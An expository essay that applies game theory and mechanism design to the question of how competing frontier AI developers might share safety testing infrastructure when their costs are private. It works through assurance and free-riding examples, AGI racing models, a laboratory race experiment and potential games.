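# Coordinating competing AI developers over shared safety infrastructure when their payoffs are private

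## Shared safety infrastructure and the choice each developer faces

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain them. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much of this work still happens inside each company, under its own evaluation framework.

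Shared safety infrastructure consists of test facilities, evaluators, software, incident databases or computing power that several developers use for safety work instead of each maintaining its own. Competing developers may decline to share even when sharing would lower their combined costs, because each weighs its own costs and market position. A government, an industry body or a funder can change that choice by setting rules, prices or subsidies. Economists call this party the designer, and it usually has to act without knowing what sharing is worth to any one company.

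This problem can be studied with game theory, which covers choices whose results depend on what others choose, and mechanism design, which covers rules that lead self-interested parties to a good joint result. Most theorems in these fields concern games in general, and only a few models describe AI developers. A general theorem therefore applies to these developers only to the extent that they resemble the players it describes.

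### What developers can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety infrastructure as any system or process outside an AI system, whether hardware, software or organisational, that helps research on AI safety. The paper is about rival states, but the definition fits rival companies too. Evaluation software is the easiest case. The UK AI Safety Institute built Inspect, a framework for running tests on models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built a similar one called Project Moonshot. An international network of government institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise.

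Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives a longer list for companies. Developers could test jointly, by writing and running standard evaluations together or by attacking each other's models to find weaknesses. They could also share reports of incidents and near misses, share methods and metrics, build models together for use in evaluations, and pool compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI work runs on). Felstead adds agreed pauses and common standards, though these are promises about conduct rather than shared facilities.

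Outside evaluators can also serve several developers. OpenAI has signed agreements with four such evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For incidents, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a kind of body that competitors in other industries already use to warn each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for third-party evaluation and shared incident reporting among the needs common to every area of the field.

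The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, already provides some of this infrastructure. It runs a fund for independent safety research and a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though Felstead found very few public details about how the arrangement works. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described plans for a new standards body without government oversight, to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same reporting, the body's planned work includes supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors.

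A second developer can run the same evaluation software, or read the same incident report, without taking anything from the first. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous. An hour of an expert evaluator's time or of a computing cluster is rivalrous, because only one user can have it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) similarly classifies compute, research funding and specialised talent as rivalrous, and the knowledge that safety research produces as often non-rivalrous. The paper also separates goods by whether the owner can keep people out. A test facility that admits only paying members, and has room for all of them, is a club good. Published safety knowledge comes close to a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it for long. Markets tend to supply too little of it because the company that pays for it captures only part of the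 benefit.

### What sharing saves and what it costs

Sharing most clearly saves money by avoiding duplicated work, since two companies that each build a secure environment for testing the same hazard pay for it twice. Sharing may also improve the tests. Felstead expects joint testing to catch dangerous behaviour that a single company would miss because of its own blind spots, and pooled compute to help smaller developers run tests they could not otherwise afford. These claims rest on reasoning about how such work goes rather than on measurements.

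Shared safety infrastructure also puts developers' secrets at risk. ITPro reports that the outside evaluators at OpenAI may see model checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An evaluator who later does the same work for a competitor will still know what she saw. *AI Security Priorities* suggests anonymising incident reports, combining them and limiting who may read them, which helps with part of the problem. But the details that would identify a company are often the ones another company needs to check its own systems, so removing them probably makes the reports less useful.

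Sharing can also help a rival build a better product. Evaluators look for ways to draw out a model's full ability so they can find out the worst it can do, and the same methods can improve a commercial model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to think step by step, which raised performance on many tasks and has since become part of some models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress towards it. Bucknall and colleagues are less worried about lopsided gains from shared infrastructure, since every party has the same access and can more easily notice how the others use it. That reassurance seems weak for companies, because even with equal access, a developer that is behind may learn far more from the leader's methods than the leader learns in return.

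Another danger is tampering, in which one party hides a backdoor in a system the parties built together. This seems less likely between companies that answer to the same courts than between hostile states. Companies are more likely to be tempted to divert pooled compute from safety experiments to product research.

Developers may also have to queue for shared testing, and one that waits three weeks for a slot loses sales or some of its lead, whatever the facility charges. According to 李, some people in the working group for the planned standards body doubt that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models, has the resources for the growing amount of testing. 李 also reports a fear that the new body could become a barrier to entry, with developers of openly released models left out of writing the standards.

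Competition law can also deter developers from collaborating on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025 that covered only publicly released models. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) writes that this limit may reflect fear of regulators.

### Why the payoffs are private

These savings and costs add up differently for each company, and most of what determines the total is private to the company. For example, the largest part of the cost of in-house testing may be compute that had other uses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides a limited supply of compute among serving customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Under that assumption, a test costs whatever the compute would have earned in another use. Only the developer can estimate that amount, and perhaps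 not very well.

It is even harder for an outsider to judge how much a delay matters to a developer. Waiting a month does little harm to a company with nothing ready to release, but a great deal to one that is about to overtake a competitor. Gan has no direct measurement of how strongly an earlier arrival improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership. He therefore assumes that three competing developers put half their compute into capability research, and picks the value that would lead each of them to make that choice. An official who had to set a fee or a deadline would have much the same problem.

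Internal capabilities matter because a developer with a strong unreleased model has more to lose from letting outsiders near it. Real concern for safety matters too, since a company that cares about accidents for their own sake will pay for tests that a company worried only about its reputation would skip. Public statements are of little help in distinguishing these two companies. Signing a commitment requires little, and even sincere commitments can give way under commercial pressure, as Felstead points out. Ten AI companies joined a declaration in November 2026 that promises some independent testing and early warnings, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that nobody had yet made clear how its commitments would be enforced. When companies with very different degrees of concern can all sign, outsiders learn little about any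 one of them from its signature. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that signatories of a White House accord had promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. That promise is more demanding, but outsiders learn more from it only if an unconcerned company would find it harder to keep than a concerned one would.

In game theory, a developer's type is everything it knows about itself that others do not. When at least one party does not know another's type, the parties have incomplete information. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list private information among the causes of failed cooperation, and observe that cooperation can fail for this reason even when the parties share the same goal. They study interactions between AI agents, but say the causes they list are not unique to AI systems.

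Developers find it harder to choose well when they don't know each other's payoffs, while a designer who doesn't know those payoffs is limited in the rules it can write. Suppose engineers move so often between two developers that each has a good idea of the other's testing costs. Each can then predict what the other will do, but a ministry that runs a shared facility still cannot tell which of them needs a discount to join. If it asks, both have a reason to claim that they do. Now suppose instead that a government tester has examined both companies in depth, but the companies know little about each other. The designer could set a suitable fee for each developer, but each would still have to guess whether the other will join, unless the designer decides to tell them. Usually, both the developers and the designer probably lack some of this information. The law may help to keep it that way,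 because exchanging commercially sensitive information can draw the attention of competition authorities.

### Two developers and one facility

In a hypothetical example, two developers each need a year of safety testing. A shared facility costs $50 million a year to run, whether one or both use it, and its users split the bill equally. A developer that tests alone pays $45 million a year if it is a high type and $20 million if it is a low type. Each developer is equally likely to be either type, independently of the other.

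The developers are the players in this game. A player's strategy is its plan of action, here whether to use the facility or test alone, and its payoff is what it gets from the result. Since only costs differ in the example, it is simpler to work with costs and assume that each developer wants to minimize its own. The designer, which is not a player, sets the terms before the developers choose.

Each developer's bill depends on both developers' choices. The first to use the facility pays 50 alone, but only 25 once the other joins. That saving of 25 is an externality, which is an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor is paid for. In this case, the developer that joins second isn't paid for the saving it creates. Externalities can also be harmful, as when one company's haste adds to a danger its competitors share.

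If both developers' types are public knowledge, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Two high types that share are in equilibrium, because leaving would raise either one's cost from 25 to 45. An equilibrium need not have a low total cost for the group, and there may be more than one.

When types are private, a developer must decide without knowing its competitor's type. The standard assumption about what it expects is a common prior, meaning that all the developers and the designer assign the same probabilities to the types before any developer learns its own. In the example, these are the one-half chances. Real companies have no such agreed probabilities. Their costs may also be correlated, for instance when a new kind of hazard makes testing more expensive for everyone, and a developer could then infer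 something about its competitor's costs from its own.

A strategy now specifies what the developer would do as a high type and as a low type. A Bayes–Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each type's choice is best on average over the types the other developer might have. For example, a developer that expects the other to join with probability one half faces an average bill of 37.5 at the facility, halfway between 25 and 50, and compares that with its own 45 or 20.

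To judge any equilibrium, the designer needs to know the lowest total cost the two developers could achieve. Joint use of the facility costs 50 in total, and separate testing costs a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the developers' costs of testing alone. If only one developer uses the facility, the total is at least 70, which is always more than joint use. The lowest possible total is therefore min(50, a₁ + a₂).

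| Types | Probability | Both test alone | Both share | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/4 | 90 | 50 | Share, 50 |
| One high, one low | 1/2 | 65 | 50 | Share, 50 |
| Both low | 1/4 | 40 | 50 | Test alone, 40 |

Weighting each lowest total by its probability gives an expected optimum of ¼ × 50 + ½ × 50 + ¼ × 40 = 47.5. Separate testing in every case would cost 65 on average, and sharing in every case would cost 50, so most of the possible saving comes from getting the developers into the facility. Saving the last 2.5 requires someone to know both types, because a low type should join a high type but not another low type.

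The problem arises with the mixed pair. Sharing lowers the total cost from 65 to 50, but under the equal split the low type pays 25 for tests it could run itself for 20. The high type saves 20, so it could easily cover the low type's extra 5 if the rules allowed it and anyone knew which developer was which.

Sharing a facility can also expose secrets or make developers wait. If each developer expects to lose L in these ways, sharing costs the pair 50 + 2L. Two high types still do better by sharing if L is below 20. For a mixed pair, which is the most common case, the limit is 7.5, so fairly modest expected losses from breaches of confidentiality would eliminate the gain.

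A larger omission is the race between developers. The bills above do not depend on which developer releases its model first, but in Gan's model each developer gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

The example also leaves out harm to people other than the developers. Gan acknowledges the same gap in his own benchmark, which is the pace that is best for the developers jointly, without counting benefits to customers or losses to anyone else. The 47.5 is likewise an optimum for the two companies only. When both are low types, they test separately in the table because that saves 10. If joint tests would catch faults that separate tests miss, and those faults would cost the public more than 10 a year, sharing would be better for society, but the two developers would still choose to test separately, even if they agreed perfectly.

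## Free-riding, assurance and racing: what kind of game it is

Two developers with high testing costs would each save $20 million a year if both joined the shared facility, but either might reasonably stay out for fear of having to pay the whole bill alone. The table shows their annual bills in millions of dollars, A's first, when each knows that the other has high costs.

| | B shares | B tests alone |
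|---|---|---|
| A shares | 25, 25 | 50, 45 |
| A tests alone | 45, 50 | 45, 45 |

Both developers sharing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both testing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. Neither developer gains by testing alone if the other shares, so the only obstacle to sharing is doubt about what the other will do. A developer that thinks its competitor will join with probability p expects to pay 50 − 25p if it joins, which is less than the 45 it would pay to test alone whenever p is above 0.2. It therefore needs only a little confidence in its competitor, though it would need more if the facility cost more to run.

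### Free-riding and thresholds

Suppose instead that the two developers could build a library of safety tests and incident reports that anyone may read. Without the library, each spends 60 a year on safety work. Contributing costs a developer 30, and each contribution saves both developers 20.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 50, 50 | 70, 40 |
| A does not | 40, 70 | 60, 60 |

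Whatever B does, A pays 10 less by not contributing, because it pays the full 30 for its contribution and gets back only half of the 40 that the contribution saves. B is in the same position, so each ends up paying 60 when each could have paid 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and using what others paid for without paying is free-riding. Even a developer that is certain its competitor will contribute does better by keeping its money.

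A threshold public good exists only if a minimum number of contributors pay for it. For example, a test centre for three developers might open only if at least two of them pay 15 each. It would then publish its methods and results, cutting every developer's testing bill from 45 to 20, whether or not that developer contributed. A third contribution would bring no further benefit.

| Other developers that contribute | Cost if it contributes | Cost if it does not |
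|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 45 |
| One | 35 | 45 |
| Two | 35 | 20 |

A developer does best to contribute only if exactly one of the others does. If nobody contributes, no developer gains by starting alone, and the three pay 135 in total. If two contribute, neither gains by stopping, and the total falls to 90. But each developer would prefer to be the one that doesn't contribute and pays only 20, and if two of them refuse to contribute for that reason, the centre never opens.

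The kind of game depends largely on whether the operator can exclude developers that do not pay. If only contributors could read the library, a developer that kept its money would get a payoff of 60 whatever its competitor did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. The same rule would have the same effect on the test centre. Operators can exclude users from computing clusters and evaluators' time quite easily, so pooled compute with a high fixed cost will often resemble the assurance game. Developers can free-ride on published test methods, which also have a funding threshold where no single developer can fund a usable set of tests.

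At the original facility, the low type prefers to test alone even when it is sure that the high type will join, so more confidence would not help a mixed pair. To join, the low type needs a payment or a smaller share of the bill.

A designer therefore has to know which game it faces before it chooses a remedy. For two high types, it could promise to cover the missing half of the bill if only one developer joined the facility, and it would pay nothing if both joined. The same promise would not help in the open library, where the designer needs a subsidy of more than 10 per contribution, a penalty of that size, or a way to exclude non-contributors. For the test centre, it could refund contributions if too few arrive, which removes the risk of paying 15 for nothing, but each developer would still be tempted to let the other two pay. Requiring all three to contribute would remove that temptation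 too, but any one developer could then block the centre or demand a discount.

Private payoffs make it hard to tell which game developers are playing, because a developer that plans to free-ride has an incentive to claim that it is only waiting for the others to contribute.

### Five conditions on the payoffs

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, study a broader choice than whether to join a facility. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safety, security and social impact at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that investment fall lower. Let a company's payoff be a if both companies cooperate, b if it cooperates and its rival defects, c if it defects and its rival cooperates, and d if both defect. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating, it should cooperate when

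pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Rearranging gives p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). The left side is the expected gain from matching a cooperative rival, and the right side is the expected loss from cooperating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, c exceeds a, so no value of p satisfies the inequality. In an assurance game, a exceeds c, and the company should cooperate when p exceeds (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)]. For the two high types, counting costs as negative payoffs, this threshold is 5/25, or 0.2 as before.

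Askell and colleagues derive five factors from the inequality. The right-hand column applies each of them to the shared facility.

| Factor | Change in the inequality | Example at the shared facility |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | Each developer sees the other sign up |
| Shared upside | a rises | The facility becomes cheaper to run |
| Low exposure | b rises | A guarantee covers part of the bill for a lone user |
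| Low advantage | c falls | Testing alone no longer brings an earlier release |
| Shared downside | d falls | Separate testing becomes more expensive for both |

Trust and payoffs affect each other. If a guarantee makes joining less risky for a competitor, a developer has better reason to expect that competitor to join. But trust can also discourage a developer from contributing. In the test centre with three developers, one that becomes sure the other two will pay no longer has a reason to contribute. Askell and colleagues note this exception for anti-coordination games, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of the others.

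They mainly discuss the race to the bottom, in which one company cuts safety work to move faster and its rivals follow. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, and they acknowledge that late entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research. They also ask why drug companies, which want to reach the market quickly too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make selling unsafe products expensive, which lowers c and d.

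Repetition can also change the game. A company that expects to meet the same rivals every year may keep to an agreement because a breach today brings retaliation later, and the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can then resemble those of a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues conclude that one-shot payoff tables probably make cooperation look harder than it is. That seems right for the tables in this section as long as developers can see a breach and still have time to respond. If one developer gained a decisive lead within a few months, its rivals would have little to retaliate with.

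### Racing when everyone shares the danger

A shared facility mostly changes the cost of safety work. How developers divide their resources between safety and getting ahead depends on the prize and the danger. A small example shows that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work, need not be a prisoner's dilemma, although many people describe it as one.

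Suppose whoever reaches AGI wins a prize worth 100, and two developers that race have equal chances of winning it. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and leave each developer with a payoff of −200, whether or not it had raced. For simplicity, the probability of catastrophe is the same whether one developer races or both do, and zero if both hold back. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

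| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Both race | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 70 | −20 | 0 |
| 25% | −12.5 | 25 | −50 | 0 |
| 40% | −50 | −20 | −80 | 0 |

At 25 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, since each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer neither racing to both racing. At 40 percent it is an assurance game. Each developer prefers to hold back if its competitor does, but if the competitor races, the developer loses 50 by racing too and 80 by holding back. At 10 percent both prefer racing together to holding back together, so an agreement between them would not stop the race, however large the harm to people outside the companies.

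*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, also makes the type of game depend on the probability of doom. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma on other grounds, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The type of game may also change as developers' AI models improve. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), equally capable firms pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race beyond that point.

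The size of the catastrophe has little effect on whether a developer should race against a competitor that is racing. In the bottom row, the expected loss of 80 is the same whether the developer joins or stays out, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for the timing of deployment, where the size of the catastrophe deters nobody because the loss enters every player's payoff. In the example, the loss cancels out only because a second racer is assumed to add no danger. If one racer carried a 20 percent risk and two carried 40 percent, a developer would lose 40 by staying out and 50 by joining, so it should stay out. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much danger one more developer adds, which no one has measured.

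*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, total speed rises, and so does the risk of doom if AGI arrives. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that each firm shifts a larger share of its resources to speed as more competitors enter.

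Firms in the model expect to gain from achieving AGI only if there are fewer of them than a critical number. Above that number, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains, in UChicago Harris's account, that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so it may as well try to win (the bottom row of the table). The economists also use this result to explain why some company leaders call for regulation while investing heavily in AI. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone can be better off under a rule that slows everyone.

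A single firm can also help by credibly committing to go more slowly and spend more on safety. According to UChicago Harris, its competitors should respond by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. This works in the model because rivals believe the commitment, but a company cannot easily bind itself in that way, particularly when it can reallocate compute without outsiders noticing.

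The most important result for pooled compute comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on conditional doom risk changes sign at the critical number of firms. Extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms put some of them into safety work, but they make the race more dangerous when there are many. For shared infrastructure, this suggests that a designer should consider how many developers are competing before giving them cheaper compute, and should worry more about them diverting it to capability research when there are many. This extends the model, which does not include a shared facility.

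### How much of the haste the prize explains

Gan quantifies the pressure to race with a model of a takeoff period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of compute to devote to capability research. Going more slowly gives safety research time to accumulate, and V is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the period.

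If a common rule set one research share for all the developers so as to maximise their joint payoff, it would accept another month of delay whenever V was at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing developer accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of commercial leadership, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer counts only 1/N of the danger its speed adds. The other term is the share of the prize that a developer hopes to take from its rivals by arriving sooner. It disappears under the common rule because somebody wins the prize however fast the industry moves. With Gan's values of N = 3, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the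 hurdle under the common rule.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

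The probability of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of those points, or 91 percent of the gap. If each developer first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average for the two orders is 65 percent. The contest and the failure to count all the danger strengthen each other, since a developer that ignores most of the danger it adds has more reason to chase the prize.

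These percentages also depend on how dangerous the takeoff is. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as a scenario. When he recalibrates the model to a 25 percent risk at full speed, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first, 20 percent if done second, and 44 percent on average. If the risk at full speed is below roughly 12 percent, no value of κ makes the developers choose the assumed speed.

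The result depends heavily on the calibration, because Gan fits κ to that speed and the prize then has to account for whatever discounting and the neglected danger cannot. He makes the same point about the 8.3 percent hurdle. The model gives reason to think the prize matters a great deal if developers really are moving that fast and know how dangerous it is. But they may think the danger is small, and then they would not need such a large prize to hurry.

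The 69 months are not a target for a designer either, because the benchmark counts only the developers. Including customers, who would wait years for better models, would favour a faster pace, while including the public's exposure to a catastrophe would favour a slower one. The common rule also gives every developer the same research share, so it may not be the best arrangement even for them. The model does not show which of these corrections is largest.

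Gan's results on market structure mostly agree with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although he gives each new developer its own compute instead of dividing a fixed pool. When two developers race, the research share is 11 percent and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, the research share rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent. If each new developer also adds its own danger, each may slow down a little as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

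He is less hopeful about a commitment by one company. When one of the three cuts research to 0.06 percent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. If the cut is small, rivals may speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business.

Gan's model has no shared test facility, but it does include safety research. Making that research 25 percent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept their speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66 percent. Over a range of larger improvements, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Better shared tests could have a similar effect, since a developer that feels safer has less reason to wait. In this model, they would still reduce danger on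 balance, and a rule on speed would let the public keep more of the benefit.

### A race in the laboratory

Models like these assume that developers calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people played a simple race. In every round, paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half. After the fifth round, the race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last.

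*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models and sets out its payoffs. In each round, a Safe player earns 1 against a Safe opponent and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earns 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, or the two split it if they are level. Only a winner then risks a setback that wipes out all of its earnings. The probability of the setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

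Within a round, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones, so this is not a plain prisoner's dilemma. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback can reverse that ordering. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each, while two who always choose Unsafe expect only 6.8. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the entire prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99. Even at the highest risk, choosing Unsafe once is therefore very profitable unless the opponent notices and responds.

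The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Participants chose Unsafe often in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

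The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers added afterwards. The most reliable predictor of a participant's next move was the opponent's last move. In the fullest regressions, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 in the baseline case. The evidence for an effect of position in the race was weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the regression (p = 0.048), but without a control for the participant's first move the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people choose Unsafe in response to an opponent's Unsafe move better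 than the claim that falling behind causes them to choose it.

In the follow-up, Pham and colleagues tested seven versions of language models in races of two to five players. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about its rules, the current state of a race and the payoffs. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them correct arithmetic, or changing only the labels for their answers, could change their later choices. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often reacted differently to their opponents and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models.

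A language model's choices in this game are therefore poor evidence of how a company would behave. The human data are better evidence about people, but a participant who chooses Unsafe risks only her own earnings, whereas a frontier developer might endanger its competitors and the public. Companies also have boards, lawyers, regulators and contracts, and they can adjust how much they spend on safety instead of choosing between two options. Askell and colleagues add that a company may neglect safety unintentionally, and that its rivals may not be able to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

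Such games can still test whether a proposed cause is enough to produce a certain kind of behaviour. The experiment shows that people with ordinary attitudes to risk may take dangerous shortcuts when an opponent does, which is evidence against explaining a race by reckless personalities alone. It cannot show how large that effect is among AI companies, or whether a shared facility would reduce it. An experiment closer to the designer's problem would give participants private testing costs and a facility they could join, then compare a guarantee with a subsidy.

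## Potential games: when one function tracks every developer's incentives

A payoff table shows which arrangements are stable, but a designer also needs to know where developers will end up if each keeps changing its choice to suit itself. Some games have a potential function, a single function that shows this for all the developers. When one developer changes its choice and the others keep theirs, the function changes by the same amount as that developer's own cost. A game with such a function is called a potential game.

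To define it exactly, let Cᵢ(x) be developer i's cost when x lists everyone's choices, and let x′ be the same list with only i's choice changed. Φ is an exact potential if, for every developer and every such change,

Φ(x′) − Φ(x) = Cᵢ(x′) − Cᵢ(x).

With a weighted potential, each developer has its own positive weight wᵢ, and when it moves, its cost changes by wᵢ times the change in Φ. A company short of cash that counts every dollar as two would have a weight of 2 but would still make the same choices. With an ordinal potential, only the signs of the two changes have to match, so when a developer moves, Φ falls if that developer's cost falls, rises if it rises, and stays the same if it doesn't change. Most papers use payoffs instead of costs, so moves that benefit a player raise the potential instead of lowering it.

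### Rosenthal's function for shared resources

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal found a potential for congestion games, in which players choose among resources and the cost of using each one depends only on how many others use it. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later generalised his model to potential games, as *Preference graphs* (2025) recounts. Let c(k) be the cost to each user when a resource has k users. Rosenthal's potential adds c(1) + c(2) + … + c(k) for each resource. The k-th user to join a resource incurs a cost of c(k) and adds c(k) to the sum, and a user who leaves a resource with k users removes c(k) from both. When a user switches resources, the potential therefore changes by the same amount as that user's cost.

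If k developers split a facility's cost F equally, c(k) is F/k. Developers that test alone add their own costs aᵢ, which gives

Φ = F(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) + the sum of aᵢ over developers that test alone.

The users pay only F in total. The potential is larger because it is calculated as though each user still paid the share it faced when it joined.

This construction still works when testing costs are private, because aᵢ depends only on developer i's own choice. A designer can therefore know that the game has a potential without knowing what it would cost any developer to test alone, although it could not calculate the potential's values.

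Other ways of splitting the cost also work. The weighted Shapley value charges each user the average amount they add to the cost across the orders in which users might arrive, with some orders weighted more heavily than others. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) shows that such rules produce weighted potential games. It also shows the converse, that any cost-sharing rule that guarantees a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, must produce a potential game. This matters when a designer must fix the rule before knowing the costs. A designer who knew the costs might find another split that worked for those particular developers.

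### Checking for a potential

Monderer and Shapley's 1996 test uses closed cycles, which are sequences of changes by one developer at a time that end where they began. For each cycle, add up the change in cost to whichever developer moves at each step. The game has an exact potential if and only if every total is zero. If a potential Φ exists, the totals must be zero because Φ returns to its starting value. If the totals are all zero, every path between two arrangements gives the same total, so adding up the changes from any fixed starting point defines Φ. Checking four-step cycles, in which two developers each change their choice and then change it back, is enough.

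In the example of the facility that costs 50, a high type can test alone for 45 and a low type for 20. Both start by testing alone. The high type joins and pays 5 more, then the low type joins and also pays 5 more. When the high type leaves, its cost rises by 20, and when the low type then leaves, its cost falls by 30, so the four changes sum to zero.

Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives another test. He splits a game into components according to whose choices affect payoffs, and proves that the game has a potential exactly when, in each component, the players whose choices matter all receive the same payoff. In the facility example, each developer pays either its own testing cost or 50, with a discount of 25 if both use the facility. The cost before the discount depends only on the developer's own choice, and the discount is the same for both,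 so the game has a potential. The same reasoning applies to every symmetric game with two players and two choices, including the assurance game and the open library from the previous section.

An ordinal potential requires less. According to *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026), a finite game has one if and only if it has no weak improvement cycle, meaning a cycle of strategy changes, made by one player at a time, in which no change lowers the mover's payoff and at least one raises it.

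### Why selfish improvements stop

A finite potential game always has a pure equilibrium. The arrangement with the lowest potential is one, because no developer can lower its cost by changing its choice alone. Any such change would lower the potential too, which is impossible at the minimum.

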